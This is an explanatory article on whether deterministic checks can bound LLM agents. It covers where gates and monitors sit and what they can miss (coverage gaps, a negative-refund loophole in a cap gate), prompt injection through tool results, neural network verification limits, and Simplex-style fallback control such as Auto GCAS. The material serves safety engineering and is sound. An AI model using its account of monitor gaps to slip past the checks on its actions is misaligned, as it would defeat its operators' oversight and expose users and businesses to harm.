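# Can deterministic safety checks bound a system whose decisions come from a large language model?

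## LLM-driven systems and the checks placed around them

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes text and computes how likely each possible next fragment, or token, is. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and it can then produce a letter, a plan or a computer program one token at a time. In the last few years they have connected such models to other software, so that the output can start a refund, change a file or steer a robot. Nobody can yet prove how such a model will behave on every input it may receive. One common response is to leave the model unverified and surround it with ordinary code. A deterministic check is a piece of this code that always returns the same verdict for the same input and state. The checks around a model, together with any fallbacks and restrictions, form its wrapper. Engineers and researchers disagree about whether a wrapper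 can bound what the whole system does, partly because people use "bound" for at least three different claims.

### How a model comes to act

By itself, an LLM only produces text. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* says that the model "never runs anything on its own". The developer writes a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a format for its arguments, and sends it with the user's message. If the model's output requests one of those tools, the developer's program extracts the arguments, runs the operation and sends the result back to the model as text. The cycle repeats until the model produces an output with no tool request. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle in five steps, and its example tools include one that issues refunds for lost orders. A system built this way is called an agent. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker, who works on agent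 policy at Amazon Web Services, defines an agent as something that "runs models and tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Brooker adds that the model's computation has no effect on the world until a tool runs.

An online shop might have an assistant with three tools, which look up orders, issue refunds and send email. A customer writes that a parcel never arrived. The program that runs the loop, called the harness, passes the customer's message, the shop's instructions and the list of tools to the model. The model outputs a request to look up the order, and the harness queries the database and appends the result to the model's input. The model then outputs a request to refund a certain amount, and the harness sends the money. Finally, the model produces an email to the customer and a closing remark, and the loop ends.

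*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses a similar refund case and writes each round as S → Y → A → O → S′. The state S holds the goal, the conversation, any retrieved documents, the available tools and the condition of the outside world. The model turns part of S into the output text Y, ordinary code parses Y into an action A, the environment returns an observation O, and the harness updates the state to S′. A check can intervene at the step from Y to A, because until then the refund is only a string of characters. The step from O to S′ is open to attack, since anything a customer or a web page has written in O becomes part of the model's next input. Some of that text may be a prompt injection, which is text placed so that the model treats it as an instruction.

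### Where a check can stand

A check can be placed before the model, after it, at the action, or at the physical device that carries out the action. Each position lets it inspect different information. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) distinguish several positions at the action: a network gateway between the harness and the tools, the harness itself, and the kernel, the core of the operating system through which programs reach files and the network.

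| Place of the check | What it can read | What is missing there |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model | The user's message, retrieved documents, earlier tool results | The action, which does not exist yet |
| After the model | The output text, including a reply on its way to a customer | Whether the text is true, and what its reader will do with it |
| At a gateway | The contents of each tool request that passes through | Anything the agent does by another route |
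| In the harness | Tool name, arguments, history of the session | What a background process does after the call has returned |
| In the kernel | File paths, network addresses, the process responsible | The tool or conversation behind the operation |
| At the actuator | The command to the motor, and measured position or speed | The purpose of the command |

A filter checks text, and passes or blocks what goes into or comes out of the model. A gate checks actions, and can allow a proposed action, block it or replace it with another. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) are small Python tests of a tool's arguments and the state of a database. For the shop, such a test would use the database to check whether the order exists, what it cost and whether the shop has already refunded it, without interpreting what the customer wrote.

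A check placed closer to the machine can cover more of an agent's actions, but it has less information about each one. Toyoda and colleagues count 15 routes that an agent's actions can take. By their analysis, a check in the kernel can in principle cover 13 of them unconditionally, while a simple gateway reliably covers one. But in the kernel, a refund appears only as a connection to a payment server, without the amount or the customer. Developers also can't always choose where to place a check. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the developer usually receives the result after the tool has run, which is too late for a check in the developer's own program to stop it.

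A robot or a vehicle allows a check in one more place, between the controller and the motor. A check there compares the command with measured physical quantities, so the sensors are part of its trusted base, meaning everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) treats the gate on tool calls as a descendant of the "shield", a device from control research that vets each action of a learned controller before it takes effect. A shield requires a condition on the state that code can evaluate without error, and a simplified model of how the state changes. Both are often available for position and speed, but not for email.

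### Rules a gate can and cannot keep

A policy is the set of rules a check enforces, written so that a machine can evaluate them. A trace is the sequence of actions the system has taken so far.

Suppose the shop caps each customer's refunds at c per day. The gate keeps a running total s of each customer's refunds that day and, when the model proposes a refund of v, tests whether s + v ≤ c. If so, the refund goes through and the total becomes s + v. Otherwise, the gate blocks the refund and the trace stays unchanged. Ray uses nearly the same rule for an assistant that sends email and moves money, and requires the date to come from a trusted clock. If the model supplied the date, a refund dated tomorrow would not count toward today's cap.

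The cap is a safety property, a technical term narrower than its everyday sense. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), give the standard definition. For a rule P and any trace σ that breaks it,

¬P(σ) ⇒ ∃σ′ ≼ σ such that ∀τ ≽ σ′: ¬P(τ).

Every bad trace has a finite opening stretch σ′ after which the trace is bad whatever continuation τ follows. With the cap, σ′ ends at the refund that pushes the total past c. Even if the shop later recovers the money, the trace still contains a day on which it overpaid. A gate that refuses exactly that refund enforces the cap.

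The rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" is not a safety property, because no finite trace can break it beyond repair. A refund still unconfirmed at noon on Tuesday may be confirmed on Wednesday, or next year. Ray uses this example to show the limit of what a gate can do. Once an irreversible payment has left, no later verdict can recall it, and blocking it beforehand would stop payments that were going to be confirmed. A more powerful monitor could hold the payment until the request for a confirmation arrives and then release both. Ligatti and colleagues study monitors of this kind.

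Adding a deadline can turn a requirement that is not a safety property into one. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) observes that "nobody is denied a resource forever" is not a safety property, whereas "nobody is denied it for longer than a set maximum time" is. "Every payment is confirmed within an hour" is a safety property for the same reason. A gate still cannot enforce it by blocking, because the violation occurs when the hour runs out, and there is no action to refuse. Schneider notes that some safety properties have no enforcement mechanism of this type. In practice the shop would probably reverse the order and forbid any refund whose confirmation has not already been sent, which a gate can test.

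A check is sound if it never lets a violation of its policy through, and transparent if it never blocks or alters behaviour the policy permits. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a gate that blocks every refund is sound and a gate that allows every refund is transparent. A failure of soundness is called a miss. If the shop's gate compared each refund with the cap separately and kept no running total, two refunds of 0.6c each would both pass, even though together they exceed the cap. A failure of transparency is called a false block, and a gate that stopped every refund above half the cap would produce them.

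Both words are relative to the written policy, and some policies contain terms that code cannot evaluate exactly. One of Ray's rules forbids emailing personal information to anyone outside an approved list. Code can check the recipient against the list, but deciding whether the body contains personal information requires interpreting what it means. For that, the shop would need a judge, which is a learned classifier or second model that estimates the answer and is sometimes wrong.

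### Three claims in one word

To say that a wrapper bounds a system may mean that no action breaks a written rule. For the shop, this means that no customer account receives more than c in a day, whatever the model proposes. The claim covers every possible sequence of proposals, including those that follow a successful prompt injection, and it holds if every payment must pass through a sound gate.

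The claim may instead be that a given kind of harm never occurs, for example that nobody defrauds the shop through its assistant. One person with forty accounts, each drawing slightly less than the cap, can defraud the shop without breaking the rule. Enforcing the rule guarantees the absence of harm only if every trace containing the harm also contains a violation of the rule. That premise concerns fraud and customers, and running the gate does not establish it. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) make the general point in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that exact enforcement of a policy does not show that the policy captures safety.

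The remaining claim is that harm is rarer than a stated rate, for instance that fewer than one conversation in a thousand ends in a fraudulent refund. A judge with known error rates can support such a claim, but the rate depends heavily on whether it is counted per attempt or per conversation. If a judge misses one violation in a hundred, independently each time, and a conversation contains fifty attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or roughly 40%. An error rate measured on ordinary customers is also weak evidence of how the judge will perform against people trying to fool it. Amer and colleagues recommend writing rules about meaning or effect from the start as a tolerated error rate under a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary. Discussions of guardrails often treat enforcing a rule as if it were the same as preventing the harm. Ray reserves the word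 "certified" for rule enforcement and for risk limits under explicit assumptions, and excludes "universal semantic safety".

### What determinism contributes

Deterministic checks are predictable, so an engineer can test them, replay a disputed verdict and trace it to a particular rule, but the rule itself can still be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tests deterministic logic rules that decide which third-party tools an agent may use. On 16 tools, half of them malicious, the rules reached 88% accuracy at best, so about two verdicts were wrong and would be wrong again on every rerun. In a further test, on 20 scenarios in which an agent used the tools, the logic rules, a hand-written scoring program and an LLM given the same policy all classified every case correctly. Deleting the rules about combinations of actions substantially reduced performance. In this small set of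 scenarios, the content of the policy mattered more than whether a deterministic program applied it.

The model's randomness is a smaller obstacle than people often suppose. Most of it enters when software uses a pseudo-random number generator to draw the next token from the computed probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal show that the output is a deterministic function of the generator's state, the model, its input, the decoding procedure and the numerical environment. On commercial servers, the arithmetic can also vary with how many requests the machine processes together, but engineers can remove that variation too. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab obtained bit-identical outputs over 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B, though throughput fell by about 61.5%.

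A perfectly repeatable model would still be unverified. If a certain sentence in a customer's email causes it to refund the wrong person, it will do so every time. The hard part is knowing how the model will behave on inputs nobody has tried. No one can list its behaviour for every input in advance, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of only twenty tokens.

### Four positions and what divides them

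Control engineers hold that a simple, trusted controller can bound any other controller, including an LLM, if it can take over before the physical state becomes unrecoverable. Security engineers such as Brooker hold that a deterministic layer outside the agent can bound what the agent does, whatever it has read, if every tool call must pass through that layer. Proponents of what they call guaranteed-safe AI want a proof, against an explicit model of the world, that the system's actions meet a specification of acceptable outcomes. Sceptics, including Amer and colleagues, answer that no filter can exactly enforce a rule about what a text means or brings about, although they accept that a monitor on actions can enforce some rules exactly.

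These camps are often discussing different checks, which read physical state, tool calls, a world model and text respectively. Where they do disagree, it is partly about which rules a machine can evaluate without error, how much of what people care about falls outside those rules, and whether the written rules describe the harm. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of LLM translations from plain-language requirements into a formal planning language kept the meaning.

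Blocking unsafe actions can also keep agents from completing their tasks. In one study that Dantas and colleagues discuss, checks blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. *Reason Less, Verify More* reports a case in which blocking instead raised the completion rate, by preventing an error that the agent could not have undone. All the claims above about soundness depend on complete mediation, meaning that no action can take effect without passing through the check, but most of the deployed products that Toyoda and colleagues classified are at positions with narrow coverage.

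## Why engineers verify the wrapper and not the model

An engineer who wants a guarantee could leave the wrapper aside and try to prove something about the model itself. Researchers already do this for many smaller neural networks. To verify a network is to prove that every input in a stated set gives an output in a stated set. If f is the function the network computes, X the set of inputs and ψ a test that acceptable outputs pass, the claim is

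∀x ∈ X: ψ(f(x)).

A test checks one x, and X usually contains far too many to try. Verification tools therefore search for a counterexample, an x in X whose output fails ψ (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). Finding one refutes the property, and showing that none can exist proves it. Researchers most often study local robustness, where X contains every image that differs from a given image by at most a small amount ε in any pixel, and ψ requires the classifier to give all of them the same label.

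### Exact search over ReLU cases

Many of the networks that researchers verify alternate two operations. A layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, and each neuron then applies the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with 0. Once the verifier fixes which neurons have positive inputs, the network becomes a linear function, and standard methods can decide whether the property holds. An exact verifier can work through every combination of positive and non-positive inputs. A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, although a good algorithm rules out most of them without checking each one.

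No known method verifies every neural network quickly. In the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, Katz and colleagues proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin recount, converts the logic problem 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values for the variables satisfies them all.

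Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark that uses such a conversion. A problem with n variables and m clauses becomes a network with n inputs, m + 2n hidden neurons and two outputs. One way to build a network of that size is to make each variable an input between 0 and 1 and give each clause a neuron. For the clause above, the neuron ReLU(b − a − c) equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The output y₁ is 1 minus the sum of the clause neurons, so on inputs of 0 and 1 it reaches 1 only when every clause holds. Two more neurons per variable compute ReLU(a) − 2ReLU(a − ½), which is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The output y₂ is the sum of these values over all variables. An input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 exists exactly when the logic problem has a solution.

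A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also solve every 3-SAT problem fast, which no known algorithm does. This result concerns the worst case, so it does not establish how hard it is to verify the networks people actually train.

### Bounds and their slack

Faster, less exact methods compute a range that must contain the output. The simplest, interval bound propagation, tracks a lower and an upper limit for each value from layer to layer. Take y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1. The true value of y is always 0. But each term lies between 0 and 1, and interval arithmetic ignores the fact that the two terms are equal, so it puts y between 0 − 1 and 1 − 0, which gives −1 ≤ y ≤ 1. A tool that relied on these intervals could not prove that y ≤ ½ and would have to return "unknown". Researchers call such a method sound, because it never accepts a false property, but incomplete,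 because it fails to prove some true ones.

The method CROWN keeps more information by bounding each neuron with straight lines in x. Between −1 and 1, the line (x + 1)/2 lies above ReLU(x), and the line λx lies below it for any slope λ from 0 to 1. Suppose two separate neurons compute the two terms. Bounding one from above and the other from below gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − λx.

With λ = ½, the x cancels and y ≤ ½. By symmetry y ≥ −½, so half the slack is gone. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses zonotopes, which preserve links between values by writing each one as a sum of shared unknowns, so equal parts cancel on subtraction.

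Branch and bound removes the remaining slack by splitting the problem into cases. For x ≥ 0, both terms equal x, so y = x − x = 0. For x < 0, both terms are 0, so y is again 0. Each case is easy to solve, although the bounds could not settle the original problem. In a real network, though, each split can double the number of cases, so the running time can grow exponentially, as it does in exact search.

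Slack also compounds from layer to layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of a layer that turns x₁ and x₂, both between −1 and 1, into x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Each result lies between −2 and 2. Their sum is 2x₁, which also lies between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic treats the two results as independent and gives −4 to 4. If the same layer repeats, every pair of layers doubles the true range and quadruples the computed one. After twenty layers, the computed range is 1,024 times as wide as the true range.

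Their experiments show a similar pattern in trained networks. They split CROWN's computation across two graphics processors, which forced them to use intervals for some intermediate values, and compared the results with ordinary CROWN. On digit classifiers from an earlier competition, the bounds differed by about 6 × 10⁻⁸ with two layers, up to 5.6 with four, and up to 792 with six. All the bounds were still sound, but those for six layers were probably too wide to prove anything useful. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods of this family "can make stupid mistakes due to severe overapproximations" but work well in practice.

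### What the tools manage in 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition runs verification tools on the same problems and hardware. In July 2026 its main track had 3,373 properties of 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, proved 1,982 of them and found counterexamples to 1,182, settling about 94%. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108 settled.

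The table gives the winner's results on five of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues report. "Settled" counts both proofs and counterexamples. The times are limits, so a tool may have finished much sooner.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Limit per property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, turn advice for aircraft | 13,000 | Correct advice over stated ranges of position and speed | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
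| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Same label for a box of encoded sentences | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Same label for slightly altered images | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label for slightly altered images | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label for slightly altered images | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

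Verification of ACAS Xu has improved greatly since researchers first checked its properties, when runs took from seconds to days and some never finished. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty, since the winner settled every property of a network with 138 million parameters but only 62% of the properties for transformers roughly two thousand times smaller. Transformers, the architecture behind LLMs, have an attention step that multiplies two values computed from different parts of the input, and straight-line bounds on the product are loose when both values are uncertain. The benchmark's designers had already cut the number of layers to two or three because transformers are so hard to verify. They also removed the properties that a simple method could prove, so the tool would do better on ordinary images than on the benchmark.

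Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties. This is weak evidence that ACT is reliable, because the designers had filtered out most false properties, so a tool that accepted everything would score well. Elsewhere in the competition, ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers, NeuralSAT gave 94, and even the winner gave one. A verifier's guarantee therefore depends on the verifier itself being correct. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

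### Language models

The largest language model in the recent verification work is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied its small version, which has 124 million parameters. They let every number in the input's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens, vary by up to 0.002 and tried to prove that the model's most likely next token stayed the same. They succeeded for 45 of 50 inputs when comparing only the 20 leading candidates, and for 20 of 50 when comparing the whole vocabulary, at about 18 seconds per input. These results are weaker than a full proof because they rest partly on an error estimate from sampling, which the team doubled for safety.

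The set of inputs is also very small. A change of that size covers only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest single-token substitution. The set contains no other sentence, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who writes a different one.

The computation required rises quickly from there. For GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, Zhang and colleagues tried only to prove which token one internal attention step weights most, on inputs of eight tokens. Each input took about 45 minutes. They proved the property in 41% of cases, but their attacks found no counterexample in 91%, so the property probably held in many cases where they couldn't prove it. Memory is also a limit. In a test by Vorobyov and Ilyushin, verifying a single wide layer whose weights fill about 4 gigabytes took nearly 27 gigabytes. Splitting the work over two processors halved the memory each one needed.

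Some researchers make a narrower claim instead. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks individual circuits, which are small groups of components that carry out one function, and explicitly does not claim end-to-end verification of arbitrary language models. At GPT-2 scale, it verifies a three-connection circuit that closes quotation marks, on a list of 1,280 prompts. This required removing a standard operation from the trained model and replacing some of its attention components with ordinary programs.

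Listing prompts does not scale to everything a customer might type. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, point out that a verifier which can only query a model must, in the worst case, try every input in the set, because any input it skips may be the one with the violation. They propose approximating the model by a weighted automaton, a simpler machine with finitely many states, for which exact algorithms exist. Their theory starts from a transformer with one layer, and the conversion evaluates the model on every pairing of a prefix with a suffix, each up to a chosen length. With 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of two, that is about 6 × 10¹⁸ pairs.

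### The property nobody can write down

Faster tools may well raise these limits, but they would not supply X and ψ. An engineer can write both for ACAS Xu. The input is five numbers describing the aircraft, and a property gives a range for each number and specifies which advice is acceptable within those ranges. For images, engineers use a small change to each pixel as a stand-in for "looks the same to a person". Text has no comparable measure. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while two fraudulent stories about a lost parcel may share almost no words.

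To prove that its assistant never pays a fraudulent claim, the shop would have to let X be every possible conversation and choose a ψ that rejects fraudulent refunds. But whether a claim is fraudulent depends on whether the parcel arrived. Two customers can send identical messages, one honestly and one not, and receive identical replies. No test on the conversation and the reply can tell these cases apart, so even a very powerful verifier would have no theorem about the model to prove.

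The sentence classifiers in the competition show how far researchers have got in writing properties about meaning. Their proposers took sentences from two collections, one of people asking whether they are talking to a robot and one of medical questions. They generated variants that should keep the meaning, encoded them as lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. The property is that the classifier gives every point in the box the right label. It was false for 662 of the 1,080 boxes, even though the networks had been trained specifically to satisfy it. A proof for any of the other 418 covers the generated variants and everything else in the box, but not paraphrases that fall outside it or errors in the much larger network that does the encoding.

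### Moving the proof to the check

Other properties of an LLM are easy to state. "The assistant never requests a refund above c" is a plain test on the output. No current tool could prove it for a large model over all conversations, but the shop does not need that proof, because the test itself can run as a gate. Let g pass an output y when ψ(y) holds and otherwise return a default output d, chosen so that ψ(d) holds. Then

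ψ(g(f(x))) for every input x and every function f.

The proof has two cases and does not involve the model's weights, so it still holds if the model changes, whereas a proof about a network covers only one set of weights. The main argument for verifying the wrapper is that if a rule about a single action is exact enough for a verifier, and the program can evaluate it before the action takes effect, a gate can enforce it with a tiny fraction of the work needed to verify the network.

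Verifying only the gate has limits. A gate checks one run at a time, so it cannot enforce a property that compares runs, such as giving the same answer to two phrasings of a question. A proof that the model never proposes a violation would also show that the gate never has to block anything, which verifying the gate alone cannot show. The default d must also be safe. Refusing a refund leaves the shop's money where it is, but a drone that receives no command may fall. A physical system therefore needs a fallback controller shown to be safe.

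Treating the model as an arbitrary function f is stricter than expecting it to make occasional mistakes. For example, the shop's gate enforces a daily cap c by allowing a refund of v only if the running total s satisfies s + v ≤ c. It is easy to prove that the recorded total never exceeds c, since it starts at 0 and no permitted step takes it above c. But if the model proposes a refund of −c, the test passes and the recorded total drops to −c. If the payment system ignores negative amounts, the customer can then collect 2c in one day. A developer who considered only plausible requests could easily miss this, but a careful proof over arbitrary requests exposes the mismatch between the recorded total and the money paid. The fix is to require v ≥ 0.

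Engineers of physical systems have reached the same design. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, write that direct verification of large models faces "severe scalability and specification challenges". They recommend concentrating proofs on components whose correct behavior can be specified, and surrounding the learned controller with a monitor and a verified safe controller, which is called the Simplex architecture. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, regard neural networks as untrustworthy by definition. In their design for a balancing pendulum and a small rover, the network runs in an isolated virtual machine, and the monitor and safe controller run in another. The isolation also protects against failures that a proof about f would miss, such as a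 correct command that arrives too late or an attacker who takes over the software running the network.

Verifying the wrapper instead of the model deals with the problem of scale, but only partly with the difficulty of stating what the system is allowed to do. Somebody still has to write the policy, and Dantas and colleagues identify specification as the bottleneck for LLM agents too.

### When the check depends on a network

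The argument also assumes that the gate can evaluate ψ without a learned component. Suppose the shop refunds damaged goods when a customer sends a photograph, and an image classifier decides whether the photograph shows damage. The gate is still ordinary code that tests whether the classifier's answer is "damaged", but the guarantee now depends on the classifier, and nobody can write down the set of all photographs of damaged goods. A robot has the same weakness if its gate relies on a camera and a neural network for the distance to the nearest person. Zheng and colleagues warn that perception errors carry over into the explicit model of the surroundings that such checks use.

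One way to recover a statement to verify is to describe the images through a second network. Another VNN-COMP benchmark involves a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. It reuses a network from earlier work that puts an image generator in front of the controller, so the input becomes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers for variations in the scene. Nine tools settled all 60 properties. The proofs hold for the images the generator produces, and measurements are needed to establish whether real cameras produce similar ones. A different benchmark uses detailed 3D maps of realistic indoor scenes to test whether a classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves. The best tools settled 99 of 100 properties, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

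Nesti and colleagues advise certifying any network that a safety monitor relies on. Zheng and colleagues want perception components to report their uncertainty, and to return "unknown" in conditions they were not designed for, so that the monitor can react. Where the task allows, a designer can instead base the check on a simpler instrument, such as a range sensor with a known maximum error, and add that error to the required distance.

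## The control engineers' case: a verified fallback bounds any controller

A motor responds to a command the same way whether a pilot, a neural network or a random number generator produced it. Control engineers conclude that the source of the commands does not matter for safety if a trusted monitor checks every command before it reaches the motor and a trusted fallback controller can always take over in time. The vehicle then stays out of the forbidden states under any sequence of commands, including the worst one an attacker could choose, so the proof, like the one for the shop's refund gate, does not depend on the model behind the commands.

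Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain why engineers want a proof and not only tests. In commercial aviation, a failure is "extremely improbable" if it happens about once in a billion flight hours, and a single aircraft would take about 114,000 years to fly that many hours. Nobody could repeat such a test each time a developer updated the model.

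### The safety envelope

In the Simplex architecture, an untrusted controller does the ordinary work, such as steering a vehicle toward a goal. A monitor reads the vehicle's state and the proposed command, and switches to a fallback controller if the command could lead to an unsafe state. The trusted base contains the monitor, the fallback, the switch and the sensors, but not the controller that does the ordinary work.

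The monitor has to check whether the vehicle can keep obeying a rule, not just whether it is obeying the rule now. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver or computer can stop it in time. They therefore separate the states that obey the rule now from a smaller set, the safety envelope, in which the vehicle can go on obeying it forever. The envelope depends on the brakes as well as the wall, so a car with worn brakes has a smaller one.

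Take a robot driving straight toward a wall at speed v, with clear space d ahead of it and brakes that slow it at a rate b. It needs a distance of v²/2b to stop, so it is inside the envelope when

d ≥ v²/2b.

At 0.5 m/s, with braking at 1 m/s², that distance is 0.125 m. But the monitor does not act continuously. If it checks every T = 0.2 seconds, the robot can travel another 0.1 m before the monitor has a chance to intervene. A command to continue at the same speed may therefore pass only if

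d ≥ vT + v²/2b = 0.1 + 0.125 = 0.225 m.

The robot needs more room if the command is to speed up. If it accelerates at 1 m/s² until the next check, it covers 0.12 m and reaches 0.7 m/s. It then needs 0.245 m to stop, for a total of 0.365 m. A range sensor that can overstate the distance by 0.05 m adds that much to either figure.

A short induction shows that this robot never hits the wall. Suppose it is inside the envelope at one check. If the monitor passes the command, the robot will still have room to stop at the next check, because the monitor passes only commands that guarantee this. If the monitor blocks the command, the fallback brakes. Each centimetre the robot then travels reduces the clear space and the remaining stopping distance by the same amount, so it stays inside the envelope. The robot starts at rest, which is inside the envelope, so it is inside at every later check.

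The general proof has the same form. Let E be the envelope and f(x, u, w) the next state when the vehicle is in state x, receives command u and meets a disturbance w, such as a gust of wind, from an assumed set W. The monitor passes u only if f(x, u, w) is in E for every w in W. Otherwise the fallback supplies a command that meets the same condition, which engineers must have proved it can do from every state in E. Then

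x₀ ∈ E ⇒ xₖ ∈ E for every step k.

The conditions don't restrict how the untrusted controller chooses u. The hard parts are finding E, building the fallback and making sure that f and W describe the real vehicle. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid once the vehicle behaves significantly differently from that model.

A monitor that braked at every check would be sound too, so engineers also try to make the monitor interfere as little as possible. Some designs adjust the command instead of switching to a separate controller. Suppose the robot has only 0.2 m of clear space, too little to continue at 0.5 m/s. Slowing at about 0.22 m/s² until the next check is enough to keep it inside the envelope, so it doesn't need to brake fully.

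### Checking the fallback while it runs

Proving in advance that a fallback works from every state in the envelope is easy for a robot and a wall, but often not for more complicated systems. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, note that standard methods can produce a fallback and a monitor together when the equations of motion and the limits are linear, but no direct method exists when they are nonlinear. Their variant requires no proof about the fallback because the monitor checks the fallback's actual plan each time before the vehicle depends on it.

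At every step, the untrusted controller proposes one command. The fallback controller extends it into a plan that brings the vehicle to safety. For the robot at 0.5 m/s, the plan would be "continue, brake, brake, brake", since stopping takes half a second, or two and a half intervals. The monitor simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe, the robot carries out the first command and the monitor stores the remaining three.

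Suppose the controller next proposes to accelerate toward the wall, and every plan that starts this way ends in a collision. The monitor rejects the new plan, and the robot carries out the first stored "brake". The same happens if the fallback produces nonsense, or if the simulation takes so long that the monitor abandons it. The untrusted controller regains control as soon as one of its commands leads to a plan that passes.

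Mehmood and colleagues call a plan permanently safe if the vehicle obeys the rule throughout the plan and would still obey it while repeating the last command forever. Their safety theorem assumes that the vehicle starts with such a plan in storage and that the monitor accepts only permanently safe plans. By induction, the stored plan is always permanently safe, because the monitor replaces it only with another permanently safe plan, and a plan stays permanently safe after the vehicle executes its first command. The proof holds for any outputs of either controller, so even the fallback can be an unverified neural network.

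They show this in simulation with fifteen F-16s that must all cross the same circle. When neural networks flew the aircraft directly, two aircraft collided. With the monitor in place, the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart and moved in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

Under a second theorem, on transparency, the untrusted controller keeps control at every step if its commands always leave a safe plan available, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. Real components rarely meet the last two conditions. A fallback that misses a safe plan causes a false block, as does a monitor whose estimates are too cautious. A poor fallback therefore makes the vehicle less useful but not less safe.

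The designers' gain in the fallback puts more demands on the monitor, which must now predict the vehicle's motion accurately and quickly enough to be useful. Hobbs and colleagues point out that predictions become more sensitive to noise as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer. A simulation also checks only a finite number of instants, so it can miss a brief violation between two of them. Engineers address this with finer steps or an extra margin.

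### Auto GCAS

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force had begun fitting the system less than two years earlier.

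Auto GCAS has the same parts as Simplex, with a human pilot as the untrusted controller. It compares the aircraft's position and predicted path with a stored digital terrain map. If it predicts a collision, it waits until the last moment when recovery is possible, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The procedure does not depend on why the pilot is flying at the ground, so it is the same for a pilot who is unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on a target.

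The accidents it addresses were common. Fabara (2012), writing for the Air Force's 412th Test Wing, counts 34 cases between 1992 and 2004 in which an F-16 under control flew into terrain, with 24 deaths. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the system has since saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 F-16s. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division announced in December 2026 that Israel's F-16s would receive the system, and cited at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft saved. That figure may be several years out of date, since Lockheed Martin's page gives the same total but describes events of 2019 and 2020 as still to come. The system was extended to the F-35 in 2019,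 and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the Navy will begin fitting it too.

These rescues are good evidence that a simple program can successfully take over from a failing controller at the last second. They do not give a failure rate, which would require the number of crashes that happened with the system installed and working. The laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such accidents, so even its developers do not treat the bound as absolute. The terrain map, the navigation and the model of the aircraft's performance belong to the trusted base. The bound covers only collisions with the ground, and avoiding other aircraft required a separate system.

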